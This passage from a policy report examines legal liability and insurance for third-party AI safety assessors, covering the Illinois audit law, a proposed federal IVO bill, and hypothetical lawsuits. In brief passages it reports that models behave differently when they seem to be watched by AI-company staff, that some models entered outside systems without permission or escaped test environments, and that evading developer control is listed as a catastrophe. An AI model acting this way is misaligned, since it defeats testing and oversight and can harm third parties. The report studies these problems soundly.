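3. Its controls prevent its models from entering outside computer systems in unexpected ways.

The firm could sign the first two, which resemble the work behind a SOC 2 report, if the records were good. The third comes close to the White House's description of what the companies' controls are for. Legal protection would not help the firm much with the third, because nobody has defined "unexpected" or said whether one minor intrusion in a year would count as a failure. There is also no reliable way to gather enough evidence.

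Evidence is limited partly because ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If a model fails a random task with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000, and a model that performs a million such tasks a day might then fail 1,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

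This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August 2026 that models change their behavior depending on who appears to be using them. They were somewhat more cautious with people who appeared to work for AI companies. The effects were small on average, but the visible reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

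Apollo had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It said it gave no conclusion because its tests could not produce enough evidence. A cap on damages would not have improved those tests. Apollo may also have worried about lawsuits, but its stated reason is enough to explain the decision.

The UK's AI Security Institute offers another rough test of whether fear of ruinous liability keeps assessors from giving strong opinions on safety. It is a government body that evaluates frontier models before release, and a lawsuit would not bankrupt it. Yet in 2024, under its earlier name, it said it did not aim to designate any system as "safe." A government has political reasons to avoid vouching for a company's product, so the institute's caution has more than one possible cause.

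An unfavorable opinion requires much less evidence. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their test environments. If the criterion was that no model ever does this, one confirmed case would justify an adverse opinion, but no number of months without a case could show as conclusively that the criterion was met. Assessors may therefore find it easier to sign that a developer's controls failed than that they work, regardless of what courts do.

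Other problems have little to do with the law. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role. But auditors who work beside a company's staff for months can become their friends, and Edwards calls embedding auditors a recipe for "cultural capture."

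According to CPABC, the accountants' association in British Columbia, clear and consistent criteria for auditing AI are still emerging (*The trust problem with AI*). Brundage and colleagues recommend their lowest level of assurance as a baseline for frontier AI and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think the top two levels are still out of reach. Legal protection alone cannot bring them closer, though it might encourage firms to invest in the methods those levels require.

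The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those standards could let an auditor check the third claim, for example by defining "intrusion" and setting a maximum number of intrusions per million hours of use. But the companies would be setting the criteria for their own audits, much as the European platforms supplied definitions for theirs.

Liability would matter most for claims that an assessor can verify but that involve a possible catastrophe. Suppose a developer states that its filter against requests for help with biological weapons ran on every conversation last year and met a written accuracy target. A competent firm could probably gather the evidence to check this. But if the firm signed and the filter had been off for a week, which someone used to plan an attack, the victims would have a plausible complaint against the firm. It would have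 earned an ordinary fee for ordinary control work while risking a far larger loss than on a normal SOC 2 report. A liability cap or insurance could change whether a firm signs this kind of opinion.

### Insurance for developers and their customers

An AI failure can lead to claims against the developer, the business that used the system and the firm that assessed it. These parties buy different policies, and insurers have paid much less attention to the assessor than to the other two.

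Many ordinary business policies never mentioned AI, so they might have covered AI losses by default, but insurers have begun to exclude them. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked state regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. Insurers don't have to apply these optional exclusions to every customer, and some may keep the cover in place for a higher premium.

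Insurers mainly fear many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused thousands of losses.

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that other insurers had begun to cover losses from faulty AI tools such as customer service chatbots. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a specialist firm, sells cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and AIUC arranges policies for companies whose agents meet its standard. These policies suit measurable business losses. If a chatbot promises customers refunds they are not owed, an insurer can estimate the number of conversations, the error rate and the average cost of a mistake.

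The insurance available to frontier developers is small compared with their possible losses. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by late 2025, though some people familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower. That year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had used pirated books. The settlement, in a case without physical injury, was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover.

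A September 2026 Lawfare article, whose author has a commercial interest in the subject, proposed a mutual insurer. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, who would have the same reason as nuclear operators to watch each other's safety. It also doesn't need outside shareholders to take on a risk that nobody can price. But the small number of members would limit how much it could pay. If six developers each paid in $200 million a year, the fund would hold $3.6 billion after three years, not counting claims or investment income. A $20 billion disaster at that point would leave $16.4 billion unpaid. The members could promise to contribute more after a disaster, but a shared flaw in their testing could leave several unable to pay.

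A developer's insurance does not necessarily protect the assessor, because it normally pays only for what the developer owes. If injured people also sue the assessor, it needs its own insurance unless the developer's policy names it. After paying the developer's claims, the insurer may also try to recover some of the money from the assessor by arguing that a careful examination would have prevented the loss.

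### Insurance for the assessor

Accountants, engineers and other advisers buy professional liability insurance, which pays for their legal defense and for damages if their work was careless. Less is publicly known about AI assessors' cover than about developers' insurance, because firms rarely publish their coverage limits and most AI assessors are too new to have a history of claims. But the way these policies usually work suggests several gaps in assessors' cover.

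One possible gap in coverage is physical injury. American professional liability policies often exclude it because they are meant for clients' financial losses, while general business policies cover injuries but often exclude mistakes in professional services. If people injured in an AI-assisted attack sued an assessor, each insurer could argue that the other policy should pay. The assessor would need a policy that explicitly covers injuries caused by professional mistakes, as engineers' policies often do.

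The new AI exclusions could create another gap in cover. W. R. Berkley drafted one for both professional liability and company directors' insurance. It excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. This would probably include a lawsuit accusing an assessor of missing a fault in a developer's model, so a firm could pay for professional liability insurance that doesn't cover its main business.

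Professional liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, not mistakes made during that period. Suppose an assessor signs an opinion in 2027, its insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2029, and victims sue in 2030. The assessor would have no cover, because its 2027 policy has ended and its current one excludes AI. A signer therefore needs some assurance that it can renew cover for its AI work for years after signing, or it has to buy an extended period for reporting claims.

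The largest problem is the amount of coverage. If a specialist firm has a $10 million policy and legal costs count toward the limit, a $4 million defense leaves $6 million for damages, which would pay 0.6 percent of a $1 billion award. The policy could still be valuable to the founders, because it might save their firm from the cost of a lawsuit it eventually won, but it would do much less for the people injured. The big accounting networks can also draw on their captive insurers, but their member firms may not want to risk that money on AI.

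A developer could instead buy insurance that covers its assessor for a single engagement. Builders sometimes buy such insurance for the architects and engineers on a large project. Unlike a promise by the developer to cover the assessor's losses, the policy would still pay if the developer went bankrupt. The policy could require the assessor to pay the first part of any claim, up to an amount it could survive, so that it still has a reason to be careful.

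An insurer would first want to know what a competent assessment involves, how often assessors miss serious faults and how much one mistake could cost. It could limit its losses with a maximum payout, but it would still need a settled standard for the work and some years of results to answer the first two questions. The lack of standards therefore makes a strong conclusion hard to insure as well as hard to reach. An insurer may be willing to cover a narrow opinion on well-kept records long before it covers one on whether a frontier model's controls work.

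## How existing law and new AI bills would treat a signer

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the auditor will sign under ordinary liability law. Some members of Congress have proposed a federal scheme in which a licensed assessor would almost never owe damages for a catastrophe.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and hire a third party to audit its compliance. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the audit the main difference between the Illinois law and similar ones in California and New York.

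The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit covers more than the framework, because the same section of the Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a chief executive says publicly that the company's models cannot help anyone build a weapon, although an internal test found that they can. An auditor who certified substantial compliance without checking that statement would be taking a risk.

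The Act does not set a level of assurance. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their standards for auditing financial accounts. For other subjects they normally follow the AICPA's attestation standards, which forbid limited assurance on compliance with a law or on internal controls, so an accounting firm would have to choose between reasonable assurance and agreed-upon procedures. Agreed-upon procedures produce no conclusion on whether the developer complied, so only a strong opinion, one giving reasonable assurance, seems to satisfy both the Act and the profession's rules. Those rules do not bind a specialist that isn't an accounting firm, so it could try to meet the Act's requirement with a weaker conclusion.

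The Act neither caps signers' liability nor gives them a safe harbor, and it sets no penalty for an auditor that misstates its results. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from developers. Private parties cannot sue for violations of the Act, but they keep their rights under other laws, so someone injured by an AI system could still sue the auditor for negligence.

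An older statute, the Illinois Public Accounting Act, may protect accounting firms. Except in cases of fraud or intentional misrepresentation, a licensed firm is liable to someone other than its client only if it knew that the client primarily wanted the work to benefit or influence that particular person. A bystander would rarely meet this test. Courts would first have to decide whether the statute covers AI safety audits. If it does, accounting firms would have a protection that specialists such as METR lack.

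### What a federal IVO would sign

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Section 112 would require each developer with annual revenue above $500 million to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private body. In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Trahan and four other cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as drawn from the June draft.

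The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists no action since 23 July, when the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

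Under section 112, the IVO's lead partner would sign two kinds of statement. One is a certificate, attached to each assessment report, that the report "is accurate and does not omit any material information", that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed federal regulations. The partner certifies accuracy as a fact, without a qualification such as "to the best of our knowledge". If a developer hid a failed test from a careful IVO, the report could be inaccurate and the partner's certificate false.

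The partner also signs an opinion on whether the developer's response to the IVO's recommendations is adequate to "ensure acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, the test is:

p × L < B

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause and B is the expected benefit. If a model is expected to bring benefits of $50 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the risk is acceptable when its probability is below 5 percent. A partner could then sign a favorable opinion on a model with a 4 percent chance of causing that catastrophe, which few readers would expect from the words "acceptable" and "ensure".

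An IVO would approve this model if it put the probability at 1 percent and reject it at 10 percent, but it has no reliable way to measure the probability. Neither the draft nor the bill sets a level of assurance. The partner only has to state the IVO's "professional judgment", which makes the opinion easier to defend in court than the certificate.

Under the June draft, a partner might also have had to sign before receiving the developer's written description of what it had done. The developer had to submit the signed opinion to the government within 30 days of the assessment, but could wait another 14 days before giving the IVO that description. Under the July bill, the developer describes its actions first, and the IVO then has seven days to sign. That is still very little time to judge a new safeguard, especially one the developer only "intends" to build.

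Both texts forbid an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but the fines in their enforcement clauses apply only to developers. An IVO that lied to the government could face prosecution under the general federal law on false statements. It could also lose its license. The June draft required regulators to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, even if the IVO had been careful. The July bill makes an exception if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. IVOs would therefore have good reason to list every weakness they could find, much as auditors who fear lawsuits give more going-concern warnings.

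### What the immunity covers

A licensed IVO would be immune from all claims for loss arising from or related to a catastrophic risk that materializes in a model it assessed. The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as a model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

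The only exception, which matches the PREP Act's, is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. Claimants must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and they cannot demand the IVO's documents until a court has ruled on any motion to dismiss. An IVO that followed the bill and all applicable government guidance has not committed willful misconduct as a matter of law, even if the guidance was bad.

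| What happens | Could someone sue the licensed IVO under the July bill? |
|---|---|
| A model helps an attacker kill 300 people, and the IVO had been careless | No |
| The same attack, but the IVO had committed willful misconduct | Yes, for deaths and serious injuries |
| A model's cyberattack destroys $5 billion of property and injures nobody, and the IVO had lied in its report | No |
| An accident injures 20 people, and the IVO had been careless | Probably |
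| Skipped tests come to light without any accident, and the developer's shares fall | Yes |
| The developer's shares fall because its model caused a catastrophe | No |
| The developer sues over an unfavorable report, and no catastrophe has occurred | Yes |

The threshold of 50 people produces odd results. If a careless assessment led to 50 serious injuries with average damages of $2 million, the IVO could owe up to $100 million, but it would owe nothing if there were 51 injuries. The IVO might also argue that, in an incident with 20 victims, a risk that could have harmed thousands had materialized, and the wording gives courts some room to agree.

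Investors could still sue the IVO if there were no catastrophe. The July bill's definition of property damage excludes lost share value, so a $2 billion fall in the value of a developer's shares could not by itself count as a catastrophe and give the IVO immunity. But if 300 people died and the shares fell as a result, the immunity would also cover the investors' losses, because they would relate to the catastrophe.

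The bill is less clear about who shares the IVO's immunity. The immunity clause names only the IVO, although an individual partner signs the certificate. The PREP Act also expressly protects a company's employees and agents, but the bill's drafters did not copy that part. Victims might therefore try to sue the partner personally. A subcontractor that ran the faulty tests would "stand in the place" of the IVO and take on its obligations, but the bill does not expressly give the subcontractor the IVO's immunity.

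The June draft, including its immunity, would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Section 112 does not settle whether an IVO that signed in the second year would still be immune if a catastrophe occurred in the fifth, which a firm worried about ruin would want to know before signing.

The July bill creates another kind of signer and gives it no immunity. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must hire a third party each year to audit whether they followed their frameworks. As in Illinois, the lead auditor signs a report on substantial compliance. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period must also retain an IVO to assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

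The sponsors evidently thought the adequacy assessment, unlike the compliance audit, needed protection. If the bill passed, it would offer some evidence on whether liability or missing criteria deters firms more. If firms readily took on compliance audits but few applied to be IVOs, fear of lawsuits would be a poor explanation, because only IVOs get immunity. Firms might be avoiding the adequacy opinion because nobody knows how to support it, or because they fear losing the license.

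The bill's duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the government first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client, so it would never take effect if no qualified firm applied for a license. Congress's audit office, GAO, would have to report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

### Immunity or a conditional safe harbor

The main argument for immunity is that no fee or insurance policy could cover the largest losses. Victims might also lose little from immunity if the IVO is a small specialist that could pay only a fraction of a large award. They could still sue the developer, which the immunity clause does not cover. The government would check the IVO's methods before granting a license and could later withdraw it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model and takes no money from corporations, welcomed the bill.

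But a large accounting firm might be able to pay several hundred million dollars, and victims would lose that money too. The loss would matter most if the disaster had also bankrupted the developer. The bill creates no compensation fund, and its licensing provisions do not require IVOs to carry insurance. IVOs would face almost no threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe, so nearly all of their incentive to be careful would have to come from the risk of losing their licenses. Regulators might hesitate to revoke a license if only two or three firms could do the work.

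Brundage and colleagues recommend a much narrower safe harbor and reject blanket immunity. The safe harbor would protect good-faith auditing under disclosed rules, provided that the auditor followed established best practices, disclosed problems responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the auditor would have to show that it had met these conditions. The safe harbor would also protect the auditor from a developer that retaliated by suspending the auditor's accounts.

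If an assessor ran only three of the 12 developer tests it was supposed to repeat and a catastrophe followed, it would probably lose the conditional safe harbor's protection because it could not show that it had followed good practice. Under the July bill, it would keep its immunity unless the victims could prove willful misconduct.

A safe harbor that requires good practice may not reassure signers much. A firm that took due care already has a defense to a negligence claim, so the safe harbor adds little until someone writes down what good practice is. Brundage and colleagues propose a body, similar to the American audit regulator, that could do this.

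The two proposals also address different lawsuits. The federal immunity would stop claims by victims, but not the example Brundage and colleagues use, in which a developer sues over honest findings. The immunity would not apply there because no catastrophe has happened. A contractual promise not to retaliate would do more to prevent that suit, and developers can make one without waiting for legislation.

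Brundage and colleagues warn against a complete liability gap, in which victims can sue neither the developer nor the auditor. The federal proposals do not by themselves create one. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, but it expressly preserved people's rights to sue under state common law. A gap could open if a state separately protected developers whose models had passed an IVO's assessment.

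### Protection for developers

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. An early version would have let developers use the certificate as a defense in injury lawsuits, but it would not have protected the body that signed. Virginia's HB 797, a 2026 bill on licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), follows the same general model, in which verification helps a developer show that it took reasonable care.

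Protecting only the developer could make signing riskier for the certifier. If a certificate defeats a victim's claim against the developer, the victim's lawyers will look for someone else to sue, most obviously the certifier. The developer would be willing to pay more for the certificate, because it would provide legal protection as well as credibility, but would also have a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would make almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a liability shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a system in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented.

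California's AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with the state, let people report auditors' misconduct, and forbid auditors from knowingly misrepresenting their findings. It would not protect either side from liability. Neither California bill had become law when the legislature finished its work for 2025.

Article 31 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires the notified bodies that check certain high-risk AI systems to carry appropriate liability insurance, unless their government assumes the liability or does the checking itself. The Act sets no minimum amount of cover and leaves injured people's claims to other law. If insurers excluded AI from these policies, a notified body might be unable to meet the requirement. The duty applies to bodies that check systems such as some kinds of biometric identification and AI in medical devices. It does not apply to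 assessors of frontier models as such, because the Act does not require notified bodies to check general-purpose models.

| Law or bill | Protection for the signer | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | None in the Act, though older law may help accounting firms | None |
| July federal bill, IVO | Near-total immunity after a catastrophe | None in the immunity clause |
| July federal bill, compliance auditor | None | None in the immunity clause |
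| California SB 813, early version | None | Certificate as a defense to injury claims |
| California AB 1405 | None | None |
| Virginia HB 797 | None under the general model | Help in showing reasonable care |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | None, and they must carry insurance | None |

### A safety opinion followed by injuries

Suppose an assessor audits a developer under the Illinois Act. The developer's framework requires it to run a filter at all times that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, but the filter switches off for a few hours each month during software updates. The assessor checks the logs only for days without updates, and in March 2029 it certifies that the developer substantially complied during 2028. The developer's head of safety reads the report and cancels an internal review of the filter. In June an attacker uses the model during an update, then injures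 40 people.

The victims could not sue under the Illinois Act, and they could not base a claim on their own reliance on the report, since none had read it. Their best argument would come from Section 324A of the Restatement, which covers people injured because a client relied on a careless service. The developer relied on the audit when it canceled its review. If the review had gone ahead and the developer had ignored the results, the reliance part of the claim would probably fail.

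The assessor would reply that it had agreed to check compliance, not to protect the public, and that the attacker caused the injuries. The victims could answer that lawmakers required the audit because of catastrophic risk, and that the filter existed to stop this kind of crime. They would still have to prove that a competent assessor would have checked the update days, that the developer would then have fixed the filter, and that the attacker could not have succeeded without the model. The case would be expensive, but the assessor would have a reasonable chance of winning because it could dispute each of these steps.

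Under Illinois's rules on shared fault, an assessor that lost in court and was less than 25 percent at fault would pay only its own share of most damages, but the victims could collect all of their medical costs from it. Suppose the damages are $120 million, including $40 million of medical costs, and the jury finds the assessor 10 percent at fault. If the developer is bankrupt, the assessor could owe the full $40 million plus 10 percent of the other $80 million, or $48 million in total, which would ruin a specialist with $20 million in assets.

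The July bill would probably not have protected this assessor from liability, even if the assessor had been a licensed IVO carrying out an assessment under the bill, because only 40 people were injured. If the attacker had injured 400 people, a licensed IVO would have been immune, while a compliance auditor that made the same mistake could have owed about ten times as much as it would for 40 injuries.

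### A safety opinion in a share offering

Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares to the public at $50 each. Its registration statement names an assurance firm and reports, with the firm's written consent, that the firm found the developer had complied with its frontier AI framework in all material respects. Six months later, a former employee reveals that the developer had skipped three required tests before a release. Nobody has been hurt, but the shares fall to $38 and the buyers sue.

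The firm's consent made it an expert under Section 11 for the part of the registration statement it certified. The basic measure of damages is $12 a share, or $1.2 billion. If the firm proved that $7 of the fall was due to a general decline in technology shares, $500 million would remain, and the buyers could collect all of it from the firm. The firm would have to prove its diligence to avoid liability. It would have a good defense if it had compared the list of required tests with the release records, but not if it had accepted the developer's word for the tests.

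The federal immunity would not help with this suit, because there was no catastrophe. An IVO could withhold its consent, as the rating agencies did in 2010, but the developer could do without it. Under SEC staff guidance, a company can make a statement in its own name, and mention that it considered outside advice, without obtaining an expert's consent. The developer could write that, after considering independent assessments, it believes it follows its framework. Investors could then sue the developer over the statement, but the assessor would not be liable as an expert.

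That is easier for everyone except the investors, and established technology companies have had little reason to do more. The 2024 annual reports of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which all develop AI models, include consents from their financial auditors but none from an AI safety assessor.
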